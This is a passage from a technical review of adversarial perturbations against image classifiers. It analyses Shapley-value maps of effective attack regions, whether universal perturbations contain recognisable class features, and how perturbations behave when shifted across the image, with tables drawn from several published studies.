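An attack that isn't allowed to change any pixels can't succeed, so the cost of the empty set has to be defined separately. Wang and colleagues extend the image's width and height by a sixth and use the cost of an attack confined to the added area. Calculating the values exactly for 64 regions would take 2⁶⁴ attacks, or about 18 billion billion, so they estimate the values from a sample of sets.

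They use two standard algorithms, the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2 and the basic iterative method for ℓ∞. The images come from datasets of everyday objects (Pascal VOC 2012), birds (CUB200-2011), dogs (Stanford Dogs) and faces (CelebA). The networks are AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. For the everyday objects the target is always "bird", and for the faces it is the opposite of an attribute such as "smiling".

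To compare the regional maps for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, each map is first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The similarity score is the sum of the smaller of the two values in each region, divided by the sum of the larger ones, so identical maps score 1. Across the 12 combinations of network and dataset, the Shapley maps for the two norms score between 0.68 and 0.76 on average. The maps of perturbation strength score between 0.47 and 0.67 on average, and they score lower than the Shapley maps in every combination. On ResNet-18 with faces, for example, the Shapley maps average 0.762 and the strength maps 0.497.

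ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks distribute their energy differently but seem to benefit from similar regions. In one example, the ℓ∞ perturbation covers a whole portrait evenly, while the Shapley values concentrate on the face. For ℓ2 attacks, the Shapley map usually looks similar to the map of perturbation strength. This is consistent with their size limits, since ℓ2 limits the perturbation as a whole and ℓ∞ limits each pixel separately, although the paper gives no similarity score for this comparison.

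Each average comes from only ten images, and some of the standard deviations are large. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5, and maps with other distributions would score differently. Comparing shuffled versions of the real maps would have provided a baseline.

Some regions in the published maps have negative values, and Wang and colleagues interpret these as regions that make the attack need a larger norm. A perfect attack algorithm would not produce negative values. Letting the attack change another region can't raise the smallest norm needed, because the attack can leave that region untouched. The negative values must therefore come from attacks that missed the smallest perturbation or from sampling errors.

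Unlike Park's patch test, this measure shows how much an attack benefits from being allowed to change a given part of a photograph, when it can rearrange its pattern if a region becomes unavailable. In the paper's opening example, the valuable regions are the head and neck of the bird in the photograph. With a universal perturbation, a bird's head may instead be part of the pattern added to a photograph of a truck.

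### Interactions inside one finished perturbation

The second calculation of Wang and colleagues is closer to the patch test because it keeps a single finished perturbation and switches parts of it on and off. The players are now individual pixel changes, or blocks of 4 by 4 pixels in the experiments. The payoff of a set S is

z(S) = g_t(x + m_S·δ) − g_ℓ(x + m_S·δ)

where g_t is the logit of the target label, g_ℓ is that of the true label, and the mask m_S sets every pixel change outside S to zero. The Shapley values share out z(all) − z(none), the total shift of the target's logit relative to the true label's. Using logits avoids the threshold problem in the two-region example. The measure does ignore the other labels, though, and one of those might win.

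In most of the supplement's examples, these pixel values highlight the same areas as the regional values, such as a dog's head or a horse's body. They highlight different areas in other examples, including a photograph of a potted plant. Maps of the same image and attack can therefore differ depending on the question asked.

Their definition of interaction needs more care. For a group G of pixels, it is

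I(G) = φ′(G) − Σ φ(i), summed over the members i of G

Here φ(i) is the ordinary Shapley value of pixel i, and φ′(G) is the value of the group in a new game where its members can only appear together. The formula for φ(i) averages over all sets of other pixels, including those that contain members of the group. So when the paper describes φ(i) as the pixel's reward when it contributes independently, this doesn't mean that the other members are absent.

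Under this definition, the interaction in the two-region example is zero, because the merged pair's value of 0.50 equals the sum of the separate values, 0.40 and 0.10. Zhang, Wang and colleagues define the interaction differently for pairs. They calculate each region's individual value with the other always absent, so the interaction is 0.50 − (0.30 + 0) = 0.20, which is the joint effect.

The problem also occurs in larger games. If we add a third region C that has no effect, A and B still gain 0.20 from being together, and the group formula still gives zero. If the payoff is instead 1 when A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise, each region has a Shapley value of 1/3. Merging A and B gives the pair and C 1/2 each, so the interaction of A and B is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. The paper interprets a negative value as conflict, but none of these regions has any effect unless all three are present.

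As written, the formula cancels joint effects among pixels inside the group and keeps only those that involve both the group and pixels outside it. How much this distorts the results in practice is hard to judge, because a real network mixes many kinds of effects and the experiments use approximations. The problem is still a good reason not to treat the resulting groups as established units of an attack.

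Wang and colleagues build those groups, which they call components, by repeated merging:

1. Estimate the Shapley value of every block.
2. Form candidate groups of four neighbouring blocks and calculate I(G) for each.
3. Merge the groups with the largest absolute interactions. They set the cut-off so that about 20% of candidates pass in the first round and about half in later rounds.
4. Treat each merged group as a single unit and repeat, until the components reach a size of 64.

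Calculating exact values would again be infeasible, so the method divides each pixel change into K equal slices. If the slices are small, the derivative of the payoff gives a good estimate of what the next slice adds, and one backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. The number of passes is then proportional to n·K·T instead of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of pixels and T is the number of samples per set size.

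They tested the method on ℓ2 perturbations for three sizes of ResNet, each in a normal version and a robust one, which was trained on adversarially perturbed images to resist them. In the table below, "foreground" is the share of components that lie mostly on the pictured object. "True label" is the share of components whose removal changes the true label's logit more than the target's.

| Dataset and network | Foreground, normal | Foreground, robust | True label, normal | True label, robust |
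|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 63.8% | 80.8% | 62.8% | 77.9% |
| Birds, ResNet-34 | 69.0% | 78.6% | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 84.9% | 58.2% | 82.8% |
| Everyday objects, ResNet-18 | 55.6% | 90.4% | 34.9% | 55.3% |
| Everyday objects, ResNet-34 | 66.2% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 63.1% |
| Everyday objects, ResNet-50 | 60.8% | 89.2% | 31.6% | 48.2% |

Both shares are higher for the robust model in all six rows. Wang and colleagues conclude that perturbations against robust models interact more on the pictured object and do more to suppress the true label. But they crop every photograph to a box around the object, which makes much of each picture foreground, and they don't report what share of randomly placed components would count as foreground.

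The "true label" figures also use absolute changes, so a component that worked against the attack by raising the true label's logit could be counted as one that mainly lowers it. These figures measure the effect of removing one component at a time, even though the grouping relies on Shapley values.

The components mostly didn't match anything a person would pick out. In one portrait, a single component covered the neck, the hair and other areas with no obvious meaning. This fits Park's observation that image-specific perturbations lack recognisable regions. The study only covers perturbations computed for one photograph at a time, so it isn't evidence about universal perturbations.

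### What a universal version would take

The simplest extension is to fix one finished universal perturbation and average the payoff over many test images. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the payoff in such methods can describe either a single prediction or a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. For a targeted universal perturbation, v(S) could be the attack success rate when only the regions in S are applied, or the average lead of the target's logit over the highest other logit. Comparing the two would show how much of a joint effect comes from counting successes instead of measuring logits.

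Perturbations suit removal tests well because removing part of one leaves the original photograph there, apart from faint edges along the cut. A researcher who removes part of a photograph has to fill the hole with something, such as grey or blur, which can itself affect the classifier.

Shapley values require regions that don't overlap, so they suit the tiles of a fixed grid but not Park's 64 random patches. They also give credit to tiles that each contain part of a feature, even if each tile scores poorly alone.

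With 16 tiles there are 65,536 combinations, so calculating Shapley values exactly on 3,000 images takes about 197 million runs of the classifier. This is feasible for a network as small as ResNet-18. With the 64 regions of an 8-by-8 grid, exact calculation is infeasible. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) gives a method with proven accuracy that needs on the order of n log n evaluations for n players (here, regions) instead of 2ⁿ. For 64 regions, n log₂ n is 384. Measuring the success rate of 384 combinations on 3,000 images would take about 1.2 million runs, multiplied by a constant that depends on the accuracy required.

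Simple random ordering may take even less computation. Shapley values are linear, so the value for an average over images is the average of the values for each image. We can therefore draw one random order of the 64 regions for each photograph, switch them on one by one and record when the label becomes "bird". Each photograph needs 65 runs, or 195,000 for all 3,000, almost the same number as Park's patch test.

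If the perturbation gains 70 percentage points in total, the average region contributes about 1.1 points, and the estimate of each region's contribution would have a standard error of at least 0.2 points. That is precise enough to identify the strongest regions, but not to rank the weak ones.

Repeating Wang and colleagues' calculation for universal perturbations would take much more computation, because every combination of regions requires a new perturbation. Averaging their image-specific maps wouldn't be a substitute, since the average would show where photographs are easiest to attack one at a time. They also measure the smallest norm that succeeds, while Park and colleagues fix the norm and seek the highest success rate. It would be easier to keep ε fixed and use the success rate as the payoff. The empty set's payoff would then be the 10% baseline, and no added border would be needed.

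Park and colleagues make about five passes through the training set to compute one universal perturbation. The 60 ImageNet classes have up to 1,300 training images each, so one perturbation takes up to 390,000 forward and backward runs of the network. Testing 384 combinations would take up to about 150 million runs, and more if each optimisation were repeated to average out differences between the results. A smaller base set would reduce the computation, but the perturbations might then work less well on new images.

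## Recognisable class features and success rates

Isolated scores and Shapley values measure how much a region contributes to an attack, but they don't describe what it looks like. The patch test is based on the claim that the most successful regions are those in which a person can recognise the target class. The published pictures mostly fit this claim, but looking like the target isn't enough to make a perturbation work. In one experiment, the researchers and the network both identified a perturbation as a sea lion, yet adding it to photographs almost never made the network classify them as sea lions.

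### What people see in the pictures

Park and colleagues stretch the contrast of their perturbation pictures, which multiplies each pixel change by about 11 for an ℓ2 perturbation of norm 6.0 on a 224-by-224 image. The stretching makes existing shapes visible without adding new ones, although it flattens the strongest peaks. The network instead receives the unstretched pattern, added to a photograph.

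In the ten ℓ2 perturbations for ImageNet-M10, Park and colleagues see dog and cat heads, birds, the outlines of cars and trucks, an insect and mushrooms. These cover seven of the ten targets. They don't mention the other three, a monkey, a fruit and a boat, so either those patterns are harder to make out or the list is only a selection.

The appearance of the perturbations depends more on the dataset than on the network. Perturbations computed on a VGG11 from 512 images look much like those for the ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, where the recognisable shape fills most of the small image, the optimisation occasionally fails for "bird" and "cat", and the failed patterns have no recognisable content. Even of the hand-picked examples from full ImageNet, Park and colleagues say only that "many" have visible characteristics of their class.

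In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed targeted universal perturbations for networks with all 1,000 ImageNet labels, under an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255. Its supplementary material has a less selective set of pictures, covering eight randomly chosen targets, including "sea lion", "barometer", "swing" and "rock python", on each of five networks. The researchers see relevant class patterns in most of the 40 perturbations.

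"Most" suggests that a few perturbations had no visible class pattern. Yet across all eight targets, five networks and four sets of training photographs, the lowest attack success rate was 16.3%, against a baseline of 0.1%. If Zhang and colleagues judged the pictures correctly, a perturbation can succeed even when a person can't see the target class in it.

Similar observations predate the patch test. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Their universal perturbations made it return nearly the same labelled scene for any input, and had local structure resembling that scene. This is less surprising than a bird's head in an attack on a classifier, whose target label has no location. The segmentation attack requires a particular label at each location, so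 evidence for a car is most useful near the pixels that the network must label "car".

Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) removed the size limit in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*. They ran the attack until every held-out test image of one class received the target label. The resulting perturbations for VGG-16 repeatedly showed salient features of the target class. A perturbation with no size limit can contain large, clear shapes, so these pictures are weak evidence about what a faint one contains.

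### The same motifs in different places

Two perturbations computed for the same target may have their effective regions in different places. Park and colleagues computed several for "feline" from different starting points, and they looked alike. They then added a penalty that pushed the perturbations to produce different internal responses in the network. The new perturbations still contained similar patterns, but arranged differently.

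The 2016 paper on universal perturbations concluded the opposite, that separate runs give diverse patterns, because the inner products between the patterns are small. To get the inner product, we multiply two patterns pixel by pixel and add up the results, so it depends heavily on alignment. For example, if we take vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternating between +1 and −1, and move them sideways by one pixel, half of the products are +1 and half are −1. The inner product of the original and the moved copy is therefore zero, although a person would call them the same pattern. Park and colleagues say more generally that it is unclear whether inner products between pixel values are the right measure of similarity.

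Akhtar and colleagues found a comparable result for the attack without a size limit. Repeated runs produced different perturbations with the same characteristic features of the target. A map of the effective regions in one perturbation may therefore not apply to the next, even for the same network and target. Researchers comparing runs would need to match regions by content as well as coordinates.

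Changing the labels affected the motifs more than changing the starting point did. Park and colleagues trained another network to distinguish the 60 ImageNet classes that make up the ten broad labels, then computed one perturbation for each of the six bird classes (a cock, a hen, an ostrich and three finches). These perturbations included the outline of a chicken, the neck of an ostrich and the distinctive colours of several species.

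When all birds share one label, the attack needs only a generic bird's head, but with six bird labels it needs features of one species. The text gives no success rates for the six perturbations, so it isn't clear whether they work as well as the general "bird" one. Park and colleagues also don't say whether an attack on the ten-label network could recover this variety of features.

The label list also matters when viewers judge the pictures. Answering "bird" for the ostrich perturbation is correct with a list of ten labels but isn't usable with a list of 60.

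### Testing what the network recognises

A simple way to test whether a network recognises a perturbation is to feed it the perturbation alone and see which logit is largest. Zhang and colleagues go further and compare all 1,000 logits. They run the network three times: on the photograph a, on the perturbation b, and on their sum c = a + b. This gives three lists of logits, L_a, L_b and L_c. They then calculate how closely L_c follows each of the other two, using the Pearson correlation coefficient:

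r(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y)

Here cov is the covariance of the two lists, and σ_X and σ_Y are their standard deviations. The coefficient is 1 if the lists rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. It doesn't change if we add a constant to every logit in a list or multiply them all by a positive number.

An invented network with four labels shows what the coefficient picks up:

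| Input | Dog | Bird | Car | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Perturbation alone | −3 | 9 | −9 | 3 |
| Both together | 3 | 11 | −11 | −3 |

The combined logits correlate at 0.55 with the photograph's logits and at 0.83 with the perturbation's, and the network classifies the combined image as "bird". In this example, the combined logits are the sum of the two sets, which are uncorrelated with each other. Under these conditions, the squares of the two correlations add up to 1, and the input whose logits vary more has the higher correlation.

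To check the method, Zhang and colleagues added together 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and ran the sums through VGG19. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. That photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of those cases. The higher correlation averaged 0.74 and the lower one 0.27.

The other 555 sums received a label that belonged to neither photograph, and the averages were closer together, at 0.63 and 0.33. So the method predicts the label well when it matches one of the two photographs, which happened in fewer than half of the pairs. The check also used pairs of full-strength photographs, which are quite different from a photograph with a faint pattern added.

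In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues report the correlations for one photograph on each of three networks. The target is "sea lion" for the first two and "fig" for the third. Each cell gives the correlation of the combined logits first with the photograph's logits and then with the added pattern's logits.

| Added pattern | Lorikeet, VGG19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
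|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Targeted universal | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Untargeted universal | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Targeted image-specific | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Untargeted image-specific | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

With a targeted universal perturbation, the logits for the combined image correlate almost perfectly with those for the perturbation alone, and the network gives the target class a probability of at least 99.99% in all three cases. Untargeted universal perturbations also influence the combined logits more than the photograph does, but by a smaller margin. For image-specific perturbations, the correlation is low even though they change the label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and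 that photographs act like noise to them, while an image-specific perturbation forms features only in combination with its photograph.

The squared correlations give some support to the second half of that conclusion. Their sum is between 0.80 and 0.91 for the targeted universal perturbations, close to the 1 that simple addition would give. For the targeted image-specific ones it is between 0.31 and 0.51, so a large part of the network's response probably comes from the combination of photograph and pattern. This reading assumes that the logits of the photograph and the pattern are uncorrelated with each other. Zhang and colleagues say that this correlation is always close to zero, but their noise result for AlexNet contradicts this, because 0.92² and 0.56² add up to more than 1, which is impossible if the two are uncorrelated. The AlexNet figures therefore need more caution than the others.

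The high correlations probably reflect agreement across many labels rather than a single huge target logit. If the two lists' logits for the other 999 labels were unrelated, the target's logit would have to be about 95 standard deviations above the rest in both lists to produce a correlation of 0.9.

The more serious limitation is that each cell describes only one photograph, and results vary between photographs. In the supplement, VGG19 still labels a picture of a pineapple "pineapple" with 99.93% probability after Zhang and colleagues add a "sea lion" perturbation. The logits for the combined image correlate at 0.85 with those for the photograph and only 0.28 with those for the perturbation. The pineapple also determines the label when they add a photograph of a jeep instead. They conclude that universal perturbations fail on some images because the photograph's own features are too strong.

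High correlation means that the network responds to the perturbation much as it would without the photograph. It also doesn't measure what the perturbation looks like to a person, who might see a sea lion, a texture or nothing at all in it. As in the four-label example, a pattern can dominate simply because it moves the logits more than the photograph does.

### A visible sea lion that rarely fools the network

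If photographs are only noise to a universal perturbation, perhaps the attack could do without them. Zhang and colleagues tried this by computing "sea lion" perturbations for VGG19 on blank white images and on Gaussian noise. They then tested the results on ImageNet photographs, as they did with perturbations computed on real ones:

| Images used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate | Attack success rate |
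|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 92.8% | 74.8% |
| COCO photographs (everyday scenes) | 92.7% | 72.3% |
| VOC photographs (everyday objects) | 92.5% | 74.1% |
| Places365 photographs (places) | 92.8% | 74.9% |
| Blank white images | 37.0% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.5% | 0.0% |

The attack needs photographs, though it hardly matters which ones. The perturbation made from white images looked much like the successful ones, and when Zhang and colleagues fed it to VGG19 without a photograph, "sea lion" had the highest logit. Yet its attack success rate was 0.1%, no better than the baseline. It changed the label of 37.0% of the photographs, but rarely to "sea lion". On the four other networks, its attack success rate was between 0.1% and 0.7%.

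The perturbation from noise images failed in a different way. It had a striped texture, and when the network was given the perturbation alone, "zebra" had the highest logit. A researcher could have told from this output that the attack was unlikely to produce sea lion predictions. For the white-background perturbation, both the network's output on the perturbation alone and the perturbation's appearance were misleading.

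Zhang and colleagues explain the white-background result by pointing out that the optimisation never had to cope with the influence of a photograph. Their loss function makes this explanation more concrete. For one image it is

max( z_other − z_target, −10 )

where z_target is the logit of the target and z_other is the highest logit among the other labels. Once the target leads by 10 points, raising it further brings no benefit. A blank image contains little evidence for anything, so the sea lion pattern has few rivals to overcome. On a photograph of a lorikeet, it must first make up the lorikeet's lead. If the white-background run used this loss, it may have stopped improving long before the pattern was strong enough to do that.

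All blank white images are also identical, so this run in effect produced an image-specific perturbation for a single blank picture. Unlike most image-specific perturbations for photographs, it had recognisable regions. This is likely because a blank picture has no details for the attack to exploit, so the attack has to create evidence of a sea lion from scratch.

Success can also disappear when the pattern stays exactly the same and the network changes. Zhang and colleagues took a "sea lion" perturbation computed for VGG19 on COCO photographs and applied it to four other networks:

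| Network attacked | Fooling rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.53% | 75.61% |
| VGG16 | 83.40% | 44.53% |
| AlexNet | 53.67% | 0.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.78% | 0.02% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.36% | 0.01% |

This perturbation looks the same to a person whichever network it is used against. It still makes the closely related VGG16 classify almost half of the photographs as "sea lion". On the other three networks it is counterproductive, causing them to misclassify even most of the real sea lions.

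A perturbation with features of the target class can still fail, even when the attacked network classifies the pattern alone as the target. The pattern also has to work when added to a photograph, and it has to suit the particular network. The white-background evidence covers only one target, and Zhang and colleagues judged the visual similarity by eye. This evidence also concerns whole perturbations, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the recognisable patches within a successful perturbation score higher than the others. All of those patches come from a perturbation optimised to work on photographs.

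### A common cause

Recognisable patches could score higher because the class features fool the network. They could also score higher because something else makes a region both recognisable and effective. Optimisation over many photographs is an obvious candidate, since evidence for the target that works on most of them may well look more like the target to a person too. (The effect of the number of photographs comes up again later, with the question of what the effective regions exploit.)

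Two results fit this second explanation. In the CIFAR-10 runs that failed, the perturbations also lost their recognisable content. Akhtar and colleagues stopped their attack once a set share of images received the target label, and found that raising this share generally made the patterns clearer but took more computation. In both cases, how far the optimisation had progressed affected both clarity and success. Neither result shows whether the clear shapes caused the success.

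Averaging over networks has a similar double effect. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) computed untargeted, image-specific perturbations for 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, computed from ten slightly noisy copies of the image on each of 270 networks. They compared these averages with ordinary perturbations from a single network, giving every pixel change the same strength.

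Four test networks correctly labelled 81.8% of the original photographs. Their accuracy fell to 63.3% when ordinary perturbations from the main attack algorithm were added, and to 13.2% with the averaged ones. Averaging also made the perturbations easier to recognise. When Menn and colleagues showed VGG-16 only the perturbations and had it choose among the 20 classes, it picked the class of the original photograph for 5.5% of the ordinary ones, about the chance level of 5%, and for 56.0% of the averaged ones.

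They also split the 200 averaged perturbations into four sets of 50 and asked twelve participants per set to choose a class for each one from the list of 20. Average accuracy was 80.7%, excluding the best and worst participant in each set. This is close to the rating test that the patch experiment lacks, but here the correct answer was the original class, because untargeted perturbations of this kind have no target class and tend to contain an inverted copy of the object in the photograph, which reduces the object's contrast.

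Menn and colleagues cut each averaged perturbation along the outline of the photographed object and applied the two parts separately, again at equal strength per pixel. The part inside the outline reduced the networks' accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack algorithm, while the part outside reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. The recognisable part was more effective, but it also covered the object, and perturbing the object might do more damage whatever the perturbation looks like. Universal perturbations avoid part of this problem, because their recognisable shapes don't follow the outline of the object in any particular photograph.

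Nobody seems to have published blind ratings for the patches of a universal perturbation. Such a study would need to word its question carefully, because asking raters whether they can see anything in a patch would measure something different from asking which of ten classes it shows. A pattern can be recognisable without showing a target class. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that universal perturbations against CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, often resemble buildings mixed with nonsensical text, even though the attacks have no target.

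Researchers would also have to control for the coarseness of the texture. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports that constraining the scale of the texture raises the fooling rate and helps perturbations work on other networks. If recognisable patches also tend to have texture at a more effective scale, that could explain some of their advantage.

White-background perturbations would make a good control for such a study. A researcher could mix patches from them with patches from ordinary universal perturbations, scale them all to the same norm, and ask people who don't know the scores to name the class in each. If patches that people recognise equally well still had very different success rates depending on how the researcher computed them, most of the difference would have to come from properties that people don't see. If the patches from white images were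 harder to recognise, the sea lion that Zhang and colleagues saw would be a weaker counterexample than it seems.

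## Moving the perturbation across the image

A bird's head in a universal perturbation might fool the network because of its content or its position. The patch test can't separate these explanations, because it leaves every patch in its original place. Park and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they shifted whole perturbations across the photographs. Universal perturbations remained partly effective after shifts that made image-specific ones useless, so at least some of their effect doesn't depend on where the pattern lies.

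### The translation test

The test uses 256 images from the ImageNet-M10 test set. Park and colleagues computed a targeted image-specific perturbation for each image, and compared these with ten universal perturbations of the same norm. In the maps for ImageNet-M10, the target is "bird". The test goes like this:

1. Shift the perturbation by a few pixels and leave the photograph where it is. Pixels that leave on one side come back in on the opposite side.
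2. Add each shifted image-specific perturbation to its own photograph, and each shifted universal perturbation to all 256.
3. Record the share of images that the network labels "bird", averaged over the ten universal perturbations.
4. Repeat for other shifts, in steps of four pixels along each axis.

The success rate of image-specific perturbations fell to the 10% baseline once the shift exceeded eight pixels, less than 4% of the width of a 224-pixel image. Universal perturbations stayed above the baseline after shifts of various sizes. Park and colleagues show the success rates of the universal perturbations on a coloured map and give no average loss in the text. They describe these perturbations as spatially invariant "to a large degree" in one place but only "somewhat robust to translations" in another.

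Wrapping the pattern around keeps all of its content and its norm, but it can cut shapes in two. If a bird's head is 80 pixels across in a 224-pixel image, about 58% of all possible shifts split it at the border, compared with 32% for a head 40 pixels across. Some of the loss at long shifts may therefore come from splitting the heads rather than from their new positions. Park and colleagues got similar results without wrap-around, but without it, part of the pattern leaves the image.

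The four-pixel steps may also make the universal perturbations seem more robust to shifts than they are. A standard ResNet-18 halves the resolution twice in its first layers, so after a shift of four pixels these layers still sample the pattern at the same points. A shift of one or two pixels could weaken the perturbation more than a shift of four, but the ImageNet-M10 map omits those shifts. Park and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 for several targets, but the caption is inconsistent about whether the grid includes every offset or only steps of four.

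Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, did test very small shifts. They computed untargeted universal perturbations for an Inception-v3 network and moved them at random by up to two pixels along each axis. They then counted how many of the sampled shifts left a fooling rate above 60% on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For a perturbation from the 2016 algorithm, only 35.9% did. Two algorithms that optimise the perturbation over random shifts raised the figure to 96.1% and 97.1%, but a version of the 2016 algorithm adapted for the same purpose reached only 38.8%. (These percentages are all multiples of 1/103, which suggests about 103 sampled shifts rather than the 738 that the paper describes.)

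This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, because a perturbation whose fooling rate drops from 75% to 55% fails the 60% test but keeps most of its effect. Two of the algorithms almost removed the sensitivity to shifts, so ordinary universal perturbations are fragile at least partly because their optimisation doesn't reward tolerance to shifts.

### Why a universal perturbation should survive a shift

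Park and colleagues sketch an argument for why universal perturbations should still work when shifted. Let T be a shift with wrap-around and T⁻¹ its inverse. As before, C(x) is the predicted label and t is the target.

1. A universal perturbation δ works on most photographs, and a shifted photograph T(x) is just another photograph. So C(T(x) + δ) = t for most x.
2. If the classifier ignores shifts, moving the whole perturbed image back leaves its label unchanged. So C(T⁻¹(T(x) + δ)) = t.
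3. Shifting a sum gives the same result as shifting its parts and adding them. So T⁻¹(T(x) + δ) = x + T⁻¹(δ).
4. It follows that C(x + T⁻¹(δ)) = t for most x, which makes the shifted perturbation T⁻¹(δ) universal too.

(The paper prints T(δ) where the algebra gives T⁻¹(δ). This is harmless, because the argument covers shifts in every direction.)

For an image-specific perturbation, the argument fails at the first step. The attack computed δ for x, and T(x) is a different image.

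Step 3 is exact when the shift is a whole number of pixels with wrap-around, apart from effects such as rounding. The other two steps assume that δ works as well on shifted photographs as on the originals, and that the classifier gives a perturbed image the same label after a shift. If both assumptions held exactly, the success rate would be the same at every shift. Since it falls, at least one of them must be wrong.

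We can put a limit on the loss. The success rate of the shifted perturbation is at least

P( C(T(x) + δ) = t ) − P( C(T⁻¹(z)) ≠ C(z) ), where z = T(x) + δ

The first term is the success rate of the original perturbation on shifted photographs. The second is the share of these perturbed images whose label changes when the whole image moves back. If the original perturbation succeeds on 75% of shifted photographs, and moving the perturbed images back changes 20% of their labels, the shifted perturbation must succeed on at least 55% of the original photographs.

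Both terms are easy to measure. Moving only the photograph gives the first, and moving the photograph and the perturbation together gives the second. Park and colleagues report neither. Moving both together would also help explain why the image-specific perturbations failed the translation test. If they still worked, the failure would come from their misalignment with the photograph rather than from the network's own sensitivity to shifts.

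### Which assumption fails

The assumption about photographs looks fairly safe. Wrap-around puts an unnatural seam through a photograph and large shifts move the main object away from the centre, but universal perturbations seem to tolerate bigger changes than these. The "sea lion" perturbations in the previous section worked almost equally well on ImageNet whether Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed them on ImageNet or on photographs of places. The drop in success therefore mainly casts doubt on the assumption that the classifier ignores shifts.

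*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) explains that downsampling makes convolutional networks sensitive to shifts, even though they apply the same filters everywhere. If a row of pixel changes alternates between +1 and −1, a layer that keeps every second value keeps only the +1s, and after a shift of one pixel it keeps only the −1s. Photographs contain little detail this fine compared with their broad shapes, but a perturbation can contain a lot of it.

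The assumption holds reasonably well on clean photographs. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels along each axis and found that the average loss of four convolutional networks varied smoothly. But an average can vary smoothly even when individual predictions change. Michaeli and Soudry checked individual predictions for two sizes of XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutional layers. After a random wrap-around shift, the smaller network kept its prediction on 83.7% of ImageNet images and the larger one on 91.4%.

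The argument requires the same stability on perturbed images, which may be much harder to achieve. An attack often leaves the target's logit only slightly higher than the original label's, so a small change in the logits can reverse the result.

Michaeli and Soudry also tested a version of XCiT that would make a good control. It uses adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses the sampling points based on the image's content, so the points move with the image. This version kept its prediction on 100% of images after whole-pixel wrap-around shifts, and lost only 2.0 percentage points of accuracy in the smaller network and 0.7 in the larger one. The design guarantees this stability for perturbed images too. If Park's test still showed a loss on such a network, the assumption about photographs would have to be wrong.

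Park and colleagues expect the argument to extend to any transformation that leaves the distribution of photographs unchanged. A photograph tilted by 20 degrees is unusual, so the argument gives little reason to expect the perturbation to work after a rotation that large. Xu and Singh sampled rotations of up to 20 degrees, and the ordinary perturbation's fooling rate did not exceed 60% at any of them.

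### Separating content from position

The translation test moves every region at once and keeps their arrangement. A full account of where the effect lies would also require moving single patches. Suppose that a perturbation has a bird's head in the centre and a meaningless texture in one corner, and that swapping them gives these invented success rates:

| Pattern | In the centre | In the corner |
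|---|---|---|
| Bird's head | 45% | 35% |
| Texture | 15% | 11% |

The patch test compares only the head in the centre with the texture in the corner, and finds a gap of 34 percentage points. The full table shows that most of this gap is due to content. The head beats the texture by 30 points when both are in the centre and by 24 when both are in the corner. Moving from the corner to the centre adds 10 points for the head and 4 for the texture.

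Testing each of Park's 64 patches at all 64 positions would give 4,096 combinations. Testing every combination on 256 images would take about a million runs of the classifier, which is a modest amount of computation for a ResNet-18.

Position probably does matter in such networks. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) made a visible 16-by-16-pixel perturbation specific to each photograph and mapped the fooling rate at each position. On a ResNet-18, the attack worked best near the centre. ImageNet photographs usually have their main object there, so Gu and colleagues also tested photographs with objects in the corners. ResNets were still easiest to fool from the centre, perhaps because central pixels affect more of the network's internal units.

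This gives a second reason why universal perturbations become less successful when moved. Sampling effects should appear after a shift of a pixel or two, while a bias towards the centre should reduce success gradually as the effective region moves outwards. The averaged map may blur that gradual decline because the ten perturbations can have effective regions in different places.

### Alignment with the squares of a vision transformer

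A vision transformer that uses 16-pixel squares divides a 224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid. The network turns the pixels of each square into a list of numbers, and its attention layers combine information across squares. Moving a pattern by 16 pixels shifts each piece intact into the next square, whereas moving it by one pixel changes which part of the pattern falls in each square.

Gu and colleagues measured what this does to a confined perturbation that initially fills one square. They compared two sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, with ResNets of similar size trained in the same way. The table gives fooling rates after shifts along one axis:

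| Shift | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny | ResNet50 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 63.3% | 30.6% | 39.4% |
| 1 pixel | 0.27% | 2.54% | 0.06% | 0.22% |
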